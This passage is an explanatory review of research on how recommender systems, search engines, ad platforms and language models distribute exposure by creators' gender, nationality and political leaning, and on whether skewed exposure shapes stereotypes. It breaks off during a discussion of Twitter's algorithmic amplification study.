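In studies of books and music, women usually get less than half of the recommendations. But they also account for less than half of the catalogue, and usually for less than half of what people already read and play. To measure the recommender's own effect, researchers compare its recommendations with both the catalogue and people's past choices. Like the fairness targets described earlier, these comparisons can give conflicting results, because women's share of recommendations may be higher than their share of the catalogue but lower than their share of past choices.

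In most tests, women's share of recommendations is fairly close to their share of users' past choices. Some algorithms give women a little less than that share and others a little more.

### Books

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Michael Ekstrand and Daniel Kluver used data from Amazon, the book-exchange site BookCrossing, and Goodreads, a social network for readers. None of the datasets records authors' gender, so the researchers used each book's ISBN to find its author in library records, then looked for that name in an international directory that libraries maintain, which lists many authors as male or female. This method gave an author's gender for 58% of the books on BookCrossing, 35% on Goodreads and 29% on Amazon. Nobody knows whether the missing books are more often by men or by women, and the shares below leave them out.

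Ekstrand and Kluver then sampled 1,000 readers from each dataset and generated 50 recommendations for each reader with several collaborative filtering algorithms. These are women's shares when the algorithms learned only which books people had chosen, not how they rated them:

| | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All books in the dataset | 30.6% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| Sampled readers' past choices | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
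| Recommended: choices of similar readers | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| Recommended: books similar to past choices | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| Recommended: matrix factorisation | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Recommended: matrix factorisation trained to rank | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |
| Most popular books | 48.6% | 39.0% | 42.4% |

Women have a far larger share of all the lists than of the Library of Congress catalogue (22.7%), which the researchers treat as a rough guide to what publishers produce. Compared with readers' past choices, the results are mixed. Recommending similar books lowered women's share by about three percentage points on Amazon but raised it by more than four on the other two sites, bringing it close to parity on Goodreads. With only 1,000 readers, differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

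Women did worse when the algorithms learned from star ratings. On Goodreads, women wrote 45.3% of the books that the sampled readers had rated, but 36.4% of the books that one algorithm recommended. That algorithm was extremely inaccurate, so a real service would be unlikely to use it.

These averages hide large differences between readers. Ekstrand and Kluver estimated how closely each reader's list followed that reader's own habits, using the equation

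logit(women's share of recommendations) = b + s × logit(women's share of past choices)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If s = 1 and b = 0, the list matches the reader's habits exactly. If s = 0.5 and b = 0, someone who reads 80% women gets a list with 67% women, and someone who reads 20% women gets 33%. For most algorithms that learned from choices alone, s was above 0.5. For those that learned from ratings, s was smaller and b was negative, so even a reader with perfectly balanced habits got more men than women.

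*User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand, 2025) found that books by women rose from around 30% of the books Goodreads users added or rated in the site's early years to just over 50% by 2011, then stayed fairly stable until 2017. Goodreads introduced algorithmic recommendations only in 2011, so they can't explain the rise. When the researchers trained four algorithms on data from successive two-year periods, the share of recommended books that were by women rose under all four.

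Readers' behaviour showed no clear change after Goodreads launched its recommender in 2011. This is only weak evidence that the recommender had no effect, since Goodreads displays recommendations less prominently than many platforms do and outsiders don't know which algorithm it used. In the same tests, exposure became more concentrated on a few authors under all four algorithms, even as women's share grew, so popularity can be a misleading proxy for gender.

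### The cost of balancing a book list

Ekstrand and Kluver also tested simple re-ranking rules that aim for equal numbers of men and women. Their better rule repeatedly picks the highest-ranked remaining book that doesn't make the imbalance worse. If the original ranking runs man, man, man, woman, woman, man, the rule takes the first man, the first woman, the second man and then the second woman. A quicker rule goes through the ranking only once, so it discards the second and third men and fills the fourth place with the man from the bottom.

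To measure how much accuracy the rules lost, the researchers hid a book from each reader's history and checked how high each list placed it. For algorithms that learned from choices alone, the better rule reduced this score by 1.7% to 8.0%, and the quicker one by 4.4% to 15.4%. A third rule matched each reader's past balance instead of aiming for half and half. Its effect ranged from a negligible gain to a loss of 4.2%.

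The true loss in recommendation quality could be larger than measured, because the rules don't restrict books whose author's gender is unknown, and a "balanced" list may contain many of them. It could also be smaller, because this test, like most tests on stored data, doesn't count good books that are new to the reader as successes.

### Music

Women have a smaller share in music than in books. For *Break the Loop* (2021), Ferraro, Serra and Bauer first interviewed nine artists, seven men and two women, whose fame ranged from regional to global. The artists generally opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all wanted platforms to promote women. They advised doing it gradually so that listeners would not react against it. The interviewers raised gender in follow-up questions, so the interviews are better evidence that these artists support the idea than that they had already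 been thinking about it. Listeners may care less, since *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) found that Italian listeners had limited awareness of gender disparities in recommendations.

Ferraro and colleagues then tested a matrix factorisation algorithm on the histories of 112,291 users of Last.fm. They counted only solo artists, because a band may include both men and women. Women made up 25.44% of the ten artists recommended to each user, almost exactly their 25.26% share of past listening. Yet the first woman appeared on average at position 6.77, and the first man at position 0.61, where 0 is the top position.

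About half of this gap arises because fewer than a quarter of the artists in the catalogue were women. In random lists, the first woman appeared at position 3.30 on average and the first man at 0.30, a gap of 3.0 places, compared with 6.2 in the algorithm's lists.

Differences in taste between listeners can also make the first woman appear later on average, so we can't conclude that the algorithm pushes women down by the other 3.2 places. If half of all listeners get lists with 10% women and the other half get lists with 40%, both in random order, women make up 25% overall. The first woman comes after an average of nine men in the lists with 10% women and 1.5 in those with 40%, so her average position is 5.25, compared with 3.0 if every list had 25% women. The first man's average position also rises slightly, from 0.33 to 0.39.

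In the Last.fm results too, both the first woman and the first man appear later than in random lists. If the algorithm had only moved women down everyone's list, the first man would have appeared earlier. Some of the gap must therefore come from giving different lists to different listeners, but the published averages aren't enough to work out how much.

A list of the most popular artists was better for women as a group. They made up 32.44% of it, and the first woman appeared at 0.13. But this method recommended only 336 different artists to all users combined, whereas matrix factorisation recommended 15,194, so a few famous women gained exposure and nearly all the others were never recommended.

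Even that result depends on which artists researchers count. Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, also used Last.fm data but included bands, which Ferraro and colleagues had left out, and classified each by the gender of most of its members. Recommending the most popular artists reduced women's share more than any other method tested, probably because the most-played male acts were mostly bands, such as Radiohead and the Beatles.

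All the algorithms that Shakespeare and colleagues tested gave female artists a smaller share of recommendations than they had in users' past listening. When the researchers repeated the test with listeners who mostly played female artists, men lost exposure instead. There were only 100 such listeners in one dataset and 400 in the other, but the result suggests that these algorithms exaggerate listeners' existing preferences and have no built-in tendency to favour men. Since most listeners mainly play male artists, the usual result is less exposure for women.

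### Moving men down the list

Ferraro and colleagues proposed moving every man down a fixed number of places. With a shift of seven, a woman in seventh place overtakes a man in first. They simulated 20 rounds in which users listened to all ten recommended artists and the model then retrained on their listening.

Evening out the positions of the first woman and the first man was evidently much easier than evening out women's and men's shares of recommendations. A shift of seven roughly evened out the first positions and reduced accuracy by 4.9%, on a score that gives more credit for good recommendations near the top. But it raised women's share of recommendations to only about 27%, less than two percentage points above their share of past listening. A shift of 20 raised the share by more than six points and reduced accuracy by 15.0%.

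The re-ranker had to move fewer artists as the rounds went on, because the model had learned from the extra plays that women received. A real service may not get this benefit, since the simulated users accepted every recommendation.

*It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) used simulations to test whether users' behaviour would change women's exposure. In the four versions, users played all ten recommended artists, played each with a 50% chance, favoured those near the top, or favoured those near the top and were also 10% more likely to play men. Over five rounds, women's exposure depended much more on the re-ranking rule than on how users chose.

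The design partly guarantees this result, because the re-ranker changes every list just before the researchers measure exposure, while users' choices affect the lists only through retraining. The simulation also included no users who strongly avoided women. It shows that a mild preference for men would not cancel out the re-ranking, but real listeners might skip unfamiliar artists or leave the service.

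The re-ranking rules also differed greatly in their effects. A shift of seven raised women's total exposure the most. Moving only the first woman to the top raised it more than FA\*IR, an established algorithm that the researchers set to target 50% women. FA\*IR intervenes only when women's share is statistically significantly below its target. At the usual 5% significance level, it would accept a list of ten with just two women, because ten tosses of a fair coin give two or fewer heads about 5.5% of the time. Without re-ranking, a few stars took a larger part of women's exposure than of men's, and FA\*IR had the advantage of closing that gap.

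### Evidence from Spotify

Unlike these tests, *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, 2020) used Spotify's own data to measure what people heard on a commercial service. Two of the three researchers worked at Spotify. They compared songs that people chose themselves, for example by searching, with songs from recommended playlists. Over 30 days in 2020, women and mixed groups accounted for 21.75% of self-chosen listening and 23.55% of recommended listening.

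Spotify's recommendations therefore coincided with slightly more exposure for women. The algorithms may not have caused this, because recommended listening included playlists by human editors. The mix of genres could also matter. All-male acts accounted for 95% of rap and hip-hop streams, while about 40% of pop performers were women or groups that included a woman. A service that recommended more pop and less rap would raise women's overall share even if it treated men and women identically within each genre.

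Epps-Darling and colleagues also studied 200,000 paying listeners in the United States. People who heard a larger share of women in algorithmic playlists also chose a larger share of women themselves, even after adjusting for age, gender and favourite genre. The researchers describe this as a link with future listening, but they measured both shares over the same 28 days. The influence could easily run the other way, since a recommender will suggest more women to someone who already plays a lot of music by women.

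Epps-Darling and colleagues did not change anyone's recommendations, and their paper states that its results are not causal. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer nevertheless cite it as a field study in which recommending more women "resulted in" users choosing to listen to women more. Showing that fairer exposure changes listening habits would require an experiment that changes recommendations.

Spotify's playlists offer a better test of whether the platform treats similar songs differently. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2018), in *Playlisting Favorites*, compared songs with similar past success, genre and musical features. Songs by women were more likely than comparable songs by men to appear on Today's Top Hits, then the most-followed of the playlists studied, but less likely to appear on RapCaviar, the main rap playlist. Many songs have several performers, so a song "by a woman" can be defined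 in different ways, and both findings held under only some of these definitions.

Comparisons like this can miss differences in quality, so the economists also looked at how songs performed after editors had ranked them on New Music Friday, a weekly playlist of new releases. If editors put a song in tenth place when it deserved fifth, it should get more streams than other songs in tenth place. Editors ranked songs by women about 0.7 of a place higher than comparable songs by men. Under most definitions, songs by women did slightly worse than men's songs in the same place, which suggests that editors favoured women a little.

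Aguiar and colleagues estimated that removing all the playlist biases would raise women's share of streams from 12.4% to nearly 15% under the strictest definition, which counts only all-female songs. Under the looser definitions, removing the biases would make little difference. They attribute women's low share mainly to the smaller number of songs by women. Among new songs on Spotify for which they could infer gender from the first artist's name, women performed about a fifth.

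This argument removes most of the blame from the playlists, but not from the industry. The economists held past success constant, among other factors, so their comparison can't detect earlier discrimination that made women less successful. They also point out that discrimination may have discouraged women from recording music at all. Women make up 37.7% of musicians and singers in the United States, much more than their share of new songs.

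The shortage of women also varies with popularity. When Epps-Darling and colleagues had experts label 1,330 artists at six levels of popularity, women and mixed groups were more common among beginners than in the middle levels. Solo women were more common again among superstars. This pattern could reflect a barrier between starting out and becoming established, but data from one point in time can't show whether women drop out there or more of them have recently started.

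### Authors' and artists' countries

There is clearer evidence that some algorithms favour creators from dominant countries. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 rounds of recommendation and retraining for about 12,000 Last.fm users. At the start, an average of 18% of a user's music came from their own country. By the end, about 11% of the songs recommended by NeuMF, a neural network, were local, and the share of American music in its recommendations was 17% higher than in users' original histories. Two other algorithms reduced local music by 21% and 7%, and the remaining two kept it close to its original level.

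Even within one country, algorithms could have opposite effects. NeuMF reduced the Polish share of Polish users' listening by 46.7%, while ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to past choices, raised it by 28.5%. ItemKNN kept the overall average close to its starting value, but it changed individual users' mix of countries more than the other four personalised algorithms did. Local artists lost exposure to artists from other countries as well as to American ones. As in other simulations, users could play only what the system recommended, which probably exaggerates the shift.

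A recommender that favours popular books can also favour writers of one nationality, even if it has no data on nationality. Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation*, added authors' citizenship to the BookCrossing data and tested nine collaborative filtering algorithms. Six favoured popular books and also recommended a larger share of American authors than readers' histories contained. The other three did not favour popular books, and they recommended a smaller share of American authors. American books were more popular on average, so the algorithms that favoured popular books also favoured American authors.

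American authors wrote about 36% of the books in the full BookCrossing dataset, but 68.5% after Daniil and colleagues removed books and readers with few ratings, so the imbalance had grown before any algorithm ran. Popularity bias harms whichever groups are already less popular. On BookCrossing these were non-American authors, whereas on Amazon a list of the most popular books would have given women more exposure than readers' own choices did.

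### Language models that recommend research papers

Newer tests examine large language models, which can recommend items without any record of a user's past choices. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) asked four models to select references from lists of candidates with invented author names, and varied the proportions of men and women. The models tended to prefer men, and also whichever gender was in the majority on the list. The preference for the majority would help women in fields where they are the majority, but would add to men's advantage in most of engineering.

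*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), by contrast, compared the authors whose papers three models recommended with the actual mix of authors, and found no significant difference in gender, race or country. The two findings are compatible, because real papers also differ in topic, quality and fame, and these differences can hide a small preference. He's experiment controlled the names, so it is the better test of whether gender itself affects the choice. The 2025 comparison better reflects the lists a researcher would actually get, although a list that matches a male-dominated field still consists mostly of men. Companies have since replaced the models in He's experiment with much more capable ones, which may behave differently.

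## Does skewed exposure reinforce stereotypes?

A stereotype is a belief about a group, for example that guitarists are men. It can be about facts, such as how many guitarists are men, or it can be a judgement, such as that men play better. An unequal list is not itself a stereotype, because a listener whose recommended artists are 25% women may conclude that few women make good music, or may never think about it.

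To show that a ranking changed a stereotype, researchers need to run a randomised experiment and ask people about the group afterwards. Ideally they would ask again later, because answers given right after seeing a page of pictures may only repeat what was on it. Several such experiments on image search show that skewed results can affect beliefs. There seem to be none on lists of songs or books.

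### Experiments with image search

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first compared Google Images results across countries. Their assistants searched for "person" in each country's main language and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. About 90% were men in Hungary and Turkey, and about half in Iceland and Finland. Countries with more gender inequality, as measured by the World Economic Forum, tended to have more men in the results. The correlation was 0.47 across 37 countries and 0.50 across 52 countries three months later, so inequality statistically accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the variation in the share of men. These figures can't show whether the search results contribute to inequality or only reflect it.

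The experiments that followed tested whether the results affect people. In the first, 130 Americans saw mock pages of image results for four occupations that most of them had never heard of, such as peruker (a wig-maker). For some occupations the page showed nine men for every woman, as in Hungary or Turkey, and for others it showed equal numbers. Participants picked a woman as the more likely member of the occupation 31% of the time after the 9:1 pages and 58% of the time after the equal pages. They then saw photographs of a man and a woman applying for a job in each occupation and chose between them. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman if they had seen the equal page.

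Before seeing any pictures, participants tended to assume that these workers were men. The 9:1 pages preserved that stereotype, leaving it roughly unchanged, while the equal pages reversed it. A second experiment, with 137 people, compared 9:1 pages with pages showing seven women for every three men. This time the male-dominated pages shifted guesses towards men, but the other pages shifted them towards women about three times as far. A third experiment, with 128 people, used the same pages and found a gap of roughly 33 points in hiring choices.

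The size of these effects is not surprising. Someone who has never heard of a peruker and sees nine men and one woman has good reason to guess that most perukers are men. Participants also answered straight away and had little except a photograph to base a hiring decision on. A real employer knows the occupation and has the applicants' CVs.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 423 Americans to three groups. One group searched Google Images for 22 mostly familiar occupations and uploaded a picture of each. Another searched Google News for them and uploaded written descriptions. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated the occupations on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), and the researchers compared how far each group's ratings were from zero.

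On average, the image group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of the text and control groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. If we read the scale as a gender balance, 0.06 is like moving from 60% men to 63%. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

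The pictures people uploaded were 0.42 more gendered than the written descriptions, so the difference in beliefs was about a seventh as large. In the peruker experiment, a difference of 40 percentage points in the pictures produced a difference of 27 points in the answers, about two thirds as large. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things, but it suggests that a page of pictures influences people less when they already know something about the job.

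Evidence that the effect lasts is weak. Guilbeault and colleagues also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures whether people are quicker to link men with science and women with the arts than the reverse. They repeated it three days later, when only the image group still showed significantly more bias than the control group. But psychologists dispute the test's reliability, and the difference between the image and text groups was not statistically significant even straight after the searches. The researchers call these results suggestive. They don't report repeating their main measure, the ratings of occupations, after three days.

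*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online images consistently show women as younger than men, although women and men in the American workforce have similar ages. In an experiment, 459 people searched for and uploaded images of either occupations or, in the control group, unrelated things. They then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Compared with the control group, those who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher.

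This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than it looks. Participants were randomly assigned to search for occupations or not, but they chose which picture to upload, and someone who already thinks of librarians as young might choose a picture of a young woman. According to the paper's summary, searching also amplifies bias in hiring preferences. The main evidence for that is a correlation of 0.58 across occupations between associating a job with women and recommending younger hires, but it comes from the control group, whose members had not searched for pictures of any occupation.

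### From pictures to playlists

Unlike image search results for "peruker", which seem to show what perukers look like, a playlist does not seem to show what musicians look like. To form a stereotype from a playlist, listeners would have to notice the performers' gender, which a band's name may not reveal, and then treat this small sample as evidence about women in music generally.

The differences in exposure are often smaller too. The pages in the peruker experiment differed by 40 percentage points, but most of the book and music recommenders discussed earlier kept women's share within about five points of their share of users' past choices. If beliefs changed in proportion to exposure, even the strong peruker effect would shrink to about three points. The gap in exposure is much wider when recommendations are compared with a list of equal numbers of men and women. People also see recommendations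 every day for years, while each image experiment lasted a single session, and it isn't clear whether small effects accumulate or people stop noticing.

No published experiment seems to have varied only the share of women in a music or book list and then measured beliefs about women as musicians or authors. The closest is probably a 12-week study by Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*. They recruited 110 people from southern Europe who did not particularly know or like electronic music, and randomly assigned them either highly varied or fairly uniform mixes of it. After four weeks of observation, participants received a mix every weekday for four weeks, then none for the last four. Porcaro and colleagues report that the music made listeners more open to the genre and weakened stereotypes associated with it.

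This study used actual recommendations and lasted much longer than the image experiments. However, it compared more varied music with less varied music, so it can't isolate the effect of hearing more women. Both groups received electronic music, so a change in both could have had some other cause.

Music can influence beliefs about groups of people in other settings. Porcaro and colleagues cite a study in which light-skinned Portuguese children showed less stereotyping of dark-skinned people after a programme of Cape Verdean and Portuguese songs. In another study, ten weeks of short lessons on Chinese music affected young students' attitudes to Chinese people. However, a lesson on Chinese music makes clear whose music it is, which someone playing a playlist in the background can easily miss.

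### Toys and job adverts

Other research on algorithms and stereotypes concerns a different problem, in which a system chooses what to show people based on their group. This can happen even if every provider gets a fair share of exposure. Suppose one company makes toy trucks and another makes dolls, and a shop has 50 customers buying for boys and 50 buying for girls. If the shop shows trucks to the first 50 and dolls to the rest, each company gets half of the exposure, which is perfectly fair to the companies, but every recommendation follows a gender stereotype.

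Raj and Ekstrand (2022), in *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess*, looked for such patterns in the search engines of the American retailers Amazon and Target. They took lists of toys that earlier researchers and campaigners had labelled as stereotypically for boys, for girls or neutral. For each toy, they compared the results of a neutral search, such as "dolls for kids", with the results for "dolls for boys" and "dolls for girls". They measured overlap as the number of products in both sets of results divided by the number in either. For military toys on Amazon, the neutral results had an overlap of 0.21 with the boys' results and 0.04 with the girls', so the researchers classed the neutral results as skewed towards boys.

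They then took the 40 toys on each site that leaned most strongly towards one gender. They report that 97% of Amazon's and 72% of Target's matched the old stereotypes, although their Amazon list has 38 matches out of 40, or 95%. The true figures are probably a little lower, because some labels differ from those in the original lists. Toy animals, for example, were originally neutral but count as a match for boys on Amazon and for girls on Target. The percentages also don't describe toys in general, only the most gendered ones. Still, Target's result is notable because the company had stopped sorting toys by gender in its shops.

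Gendered searches also brought up different kinds of products. Words that appeared only in the results for "sports for boys" included "boxing" and "rocket", while "sports for girls" brought up "bra", "yoga" and "headband". Raj and Ekstrand did not test whether these differences affect children or parents, and they left recommender systems for later research. A position paper by Raj, Milton and Ekstrand (2021), *Pink for Princesses, Blue for Superheroes*, had called for studies of both search and recommendation.

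Two studies of job adverts show how unequal exposure can arise without the advertiser intending it. When a user opens a page, a platform such as Facebook holds an auction among advertisers who want to reach them. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid and on how relevant the platform expects the advert to be.

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) placed a Facebook advert for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, aimed at all adults in 191 countries. According to the raw counts in the paper's 2018 manuscript, Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. Men therefore saw it 28% more often, and the difference reached 45% among people aged 35 to 44. Women were not less interested, since 0.167% of their views led to a click, compared with 0.131% of men's. The gap was also unrelated to how unequal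 the country was.

Price is the explanation that fits best. Suppose a careers site bids 20 cents a click for everyone, while a shoe shop bids 25 cents for women and 15 cents for men. If their adverts are equally relevant, the careers site wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, even though neither company has a view about who should become an engineer. Lambrecht and Tucker found that women's attention did cost more on average, especially at the ages where the gap in views was widest. Data from an online retailer suggested that this was because women who clicked on adverts were more likely to buy something. The price difference was a tiny fraction of a cent on clicks costing about 12 cents, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, but a small difference can decide an auction. The researchers did not vary prices experimentally,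 so they reached this explanation partly by ruling out others.

They also tried the obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the advert because American law prohibits job adverts aimed at one gender.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) found further evidence for the price explanation. When they ran identical Facebook adverts for the same target audience, the people reached were over 55% male when the budget was very small and under 45% male when it was large. But they also found an effect that price cannot explain. They ran adverts for 11 types of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so every advert faced the same competition. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male for lumber jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs.

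Facebook seems to have predicted who would be interested in an advert before anyone could respond to it. Ali and colleagues took pictures that stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them almost fully transparent, so that users saw only a white square. They aimed the adverts at everyone in the United States, but the audience was still about 60% men for those with invisible "masculine" pictures and about 45% men for those with "feminine" ones. People can't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have been classifying the images.

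These studies are good evidence that a platform can withhold information about jobs from one gender. Neither measured whether the adverts changed anyone's ideas about who belongs in a job. Such an effect is plausible for science careers, where Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that mistaken perceptions may be one reason women don't apply, but it needs to be tested separately.

### Language models as recommenders

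Large language models can tailor suggestions to what users reveal about themselves. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, prompted a model to suggest products for people of different genders and races, then examined which words and product categories it associated with each group. They conclude that the suggestions can perpetuate stereotypes. This kind of test is limited because a model told little about a shopper except gender and race has little to use besides group patterns, whereas a shop with a purchase history has less reason to rely on those patterns.

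*The LLM Wears Prada* (2025) reports that models could guess shoppers' gender from their purchases with moderate accuracy, and that they often justified their guesses with stereotypes. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes made them less certain but did not fully remove the associations. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing influenced the answers in five areas, including salary advice. Users' gender may therefore affect the answers they get even if they don't state it or list their purchases.

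The 2025 study of age and gender tested job applications and got more precise results. Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running a small model called GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 CVs for named applicants in 54 occupations. CVs with women's names described people who were 1.6 years younger on average and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. The model then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over twenty years, that would add up to a gap of 0.8 points, which is small but could matter if an employer interviews only the top few of several hundred applicants. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

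Language models can also produce unequal exposure even when they have no information about the providers. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) by 1,000 people who had stated their age, gender, race and other characteristics in a survey. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose 10 posts to recommend from sets of 100. The researchers varied the instructions and how much information the models received about each post, and ran each of the 90 combinations 100 times.

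When the models saw only the text, people aged 65 and over wrote a larger share of the recommended posts than of the rejected ones, by 3.5 percentage points. Black authors' share was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower among the recommended posts, depending on the model. Much of this arose because the models strongly favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of the oldest group's posts and 15.3% of the youngest group's. Taking topic, length, tone and similar features into account reduced the typical difference between groups by about a third. Adding information about who the authors were changed the results little, so hiding their identities would not have fixed the problem.

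The instructions given to the models mattered more. When Pagan and colleagues asked for controversial posts, men's share of the recommended posts was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rejected ones. When they asked for popular or engaging posts, the gap almost disappeared. A feed full of men arguing might lead users to associate arguing with men, but the study tested only the models' choices, not readers' reactions.

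### Should a list mirror reality, or the user's tastes?

One reply is that a list should reflect the world as it is. If nine out of ten people in an occupation are men, a page with nine men and one woman is accurate, and an equal page would mislead. This is a reasonable standard for image search, but Google Images fell well short of it on both gender and age, and its results were more stereotyped than accurate ones would have been. Across 685 occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) found an average gender balance equivalent to 57.5% men in the images, compared with 54% in the census. The images also showed an age gap between women and men that barely exists in the workforce.

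The peruker experiment suggests that even an accurate 9:1 page would help to preserve the assumption that the job is for men. If a job is 90% male, a search engine can't use the same set of pictures both to show the workforce accurately and to counteract that assumption. It could show equal numbers of men and women and label the pictures as a selection rather than a reflection of the workforce, but the experiments didn't test whether that would work.

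The standard is much harder to apply to music, because women's share of working musicians is well above their share of past listening or of new songs. A service could match any of these shares and call its list realistic.

The other reply is that recommendations should follow users' tastes, whatever pattern results. This is persuasive when the system has data on the individual's tastes, but less so when it relies on gender. If a girl has enjoyed five doll's houses, recommending a sixth is not stereotyping. But suppose 60% of girls and 40% of boys like craft kits, and 60% of boys and 40% of girls like toy robots. A shop that knows only a child's gender, and shows the toy that more children of that gender like, will offer craft kits to every girl and robots to every boy. It will show 40% of the children a toy they don't like, and it will turn a difference of 20 percentage points in taste into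 a difference of 100 points in what children see. *The LLM Wears Prada* similarly argues that language models that exaggerate real differences in buying will be worse at recommending.

A skewed list may not reflect users' tastes. After a later audit of Facebook's job adverts, Aleksandra Korolova told The Intercept (2021) that users' past behaviour might have caused the skew, but outsiders cannot check this because they can't see how the algorithm works. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test, more men than women saw the science careers advert, even though women clicked on it at a higher rate.

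## Do recommenders narrow the political sources people see?

News outlets, parties and politicians are providers too, and a recommender can narrow the range of these sources that people see in two ways. It can show some sources less to everyone, or it can give each user a one-sided feed of sources they agree with. The evidence for the first effect is stronger. On X (formerly Twitter) in 2023, news organisations made up less than half as large a share of posts in the algorithmic feed as in the chronological one. But the political gap between Democrats' feeds and other users' feeds was almost the same whether the feeds were algorithmic or chronological.

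Either kind of narrowing can occur without the other. Suppose Ana is on the left, Ben is on the right, and each gets 20 recommended articles a week from four outlets. Two recommenders could divide the articles like this:

| Outlet | A shows Ana | A shows Ben | A's total | B shows Ana | B shows Ben | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, left-wing | 9 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Small, left-wing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
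| Large, right-wing | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Small, right-wing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Recommender A shows both readers ten articles from each side, but it nearly hides the small outlets. The Gini coefficient of the outlets' exposure is 0.4 under A and 0 under recommender B, which gives all four outlets the same exposure. However, B shows each reader only articles from their own side, and someone who checked only for equal exposure would miss this.

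*Consensus or conflict* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) reviewed 60 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found more direct evidence that recommenders change what people see than that they polarise people.

### News outlets on Google

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, studied the Top Stories box, which shows news articles on Google's results pages. In November 2017 they tracked 188 search terms about serious news, recording the three visible articles once a minute for 24 hours. Of the 678 sources that appeared, 20 got 52.1% of all appearances. CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post alone got 23.0%. The researchers used a browser with no search history, so Google was not tailoring these results to past behaviour.

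Left-leaning outlets got 62.4% of appearances in Google's Top Stories box and right-leaning ones 11.3%, with the rest unrated. The ratings reflect the politics of the people who shared each outlet's articles on Facebook, not the content of the articles. Much of this imbalance existed before Google selected any articles. In a large database of online news on the same subjects, outlets rated left-leaning published a little over twice as many articles as those rated right-leaning, compared with 3.2 times as many in the Top Stories box. A preference for big national outlets could explain some of the difference, since only one of the ten most-shown sites, Fox News, leaned right.

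The same preference may hurt local papers. Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes (2020), in *Auditing local news presence on Google News*, collected 12.29 million results from searches covering every county in the United States. National outlets dominated unless the search was about a local topic, and local outlets were no more likely to appear in the results for counties that had many of them. In *How Google is hurting local news* (2020), the same researchers give an example from shortly before the 2020 election, when only 20% of the top ten results for "early voting" came from local outlets, although some of the people searching probably wanted local information.

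In *Local News in Google News* (2021), Magnusson, a Google economist writing in a personal capacity, disputed how Fischer and colleagues had measured inequality. Their Gini coefficient of 0.825 was for the whole country, so a Sacramento paper's absence from searches about the weather in Boston counted as unequal treatment. Suppose that ten counties have one local paper each, and that Google shows each paper in its own county as often as it shows the same national paper there. No county has any inequality, but the national paper appears ten times as often overall as each local one, so the coefficient for the country is 0.41.

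When Magnusson recalculated the coefficient county by county, the average fell to 0.69 for all topics together. The average for single topics was 0.456 if they were of general interest and 0.289 if they were local. This method has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out any outlet that never appears in a county's results. A paper that never appears in Google's results at all adds nothing to the measured inequality. Fischer and colleagues published a rejoinder, *Reply to: Local news in Google News* (2022).

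The critique weakens the claim about inequality more than it weakens the finding that national outlets dominate general searches. If exposure should follow relevance, there is little reason to show a local paper with no foreign reporters in a search for "Syria", but more reason to show it in a search for "early voting".

### Parties and news outlets on Twitter and X

When Twitter started to rank its main feed by algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter. They measured how many people in each group saw tweets by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and defined

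Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached / share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 10% of people with the chronological feed and 25% of people with the ranked one, amplification is 150%.

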